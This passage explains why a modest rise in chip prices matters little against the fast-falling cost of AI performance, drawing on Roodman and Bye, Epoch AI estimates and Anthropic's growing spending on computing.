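Most of the 13-fold fall also comes from things other than cheaper chips. Developers train smaller models that do as well as older large ones, and improve the software that runs them. Competition lowers prices too. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a new level of performance until others reach it. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, pointed out that AI companies may also be selling at a loss, in which case prices have fallen faster than costs.

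It is fairer to compare a more expensive chip with the falling price of computing power. Roodman and Bye write that AI has become cheaper six times faster than computing power has. At computing power's slower rate, it would take about 50 days to make up for a 6% increase. This estimate may still be too optimistic for 2026 and 2027, because it assumes that computing power keeps getting cheaper at its past rate even though memory is becoming more expensive.

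The price of one chip can also be misleading when the next generation does more work. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Our latest work*, includes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The difference reflects improvements in memory and the connections between chips. A customer that pays 10% more for an accelerator may therefore still pay less per task than with the previous model.

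Companies at the frontier, however, don't use these savings to buy less computing. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the trend is in the cost of a fixed level of performance. A developer trying to build the best model yet gains little from matching last year's model for a thirteenth of the price. It wants more chips, and more efficient software lets it do more with each of them.

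Anthropic's spending shows how strong this demand is. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. If all of it became 6% more expensive, Anthropic would pay about $2.4 billion more a year for the same computing. At the current growth rate, its annualized spending rises by that much in about 15 days.
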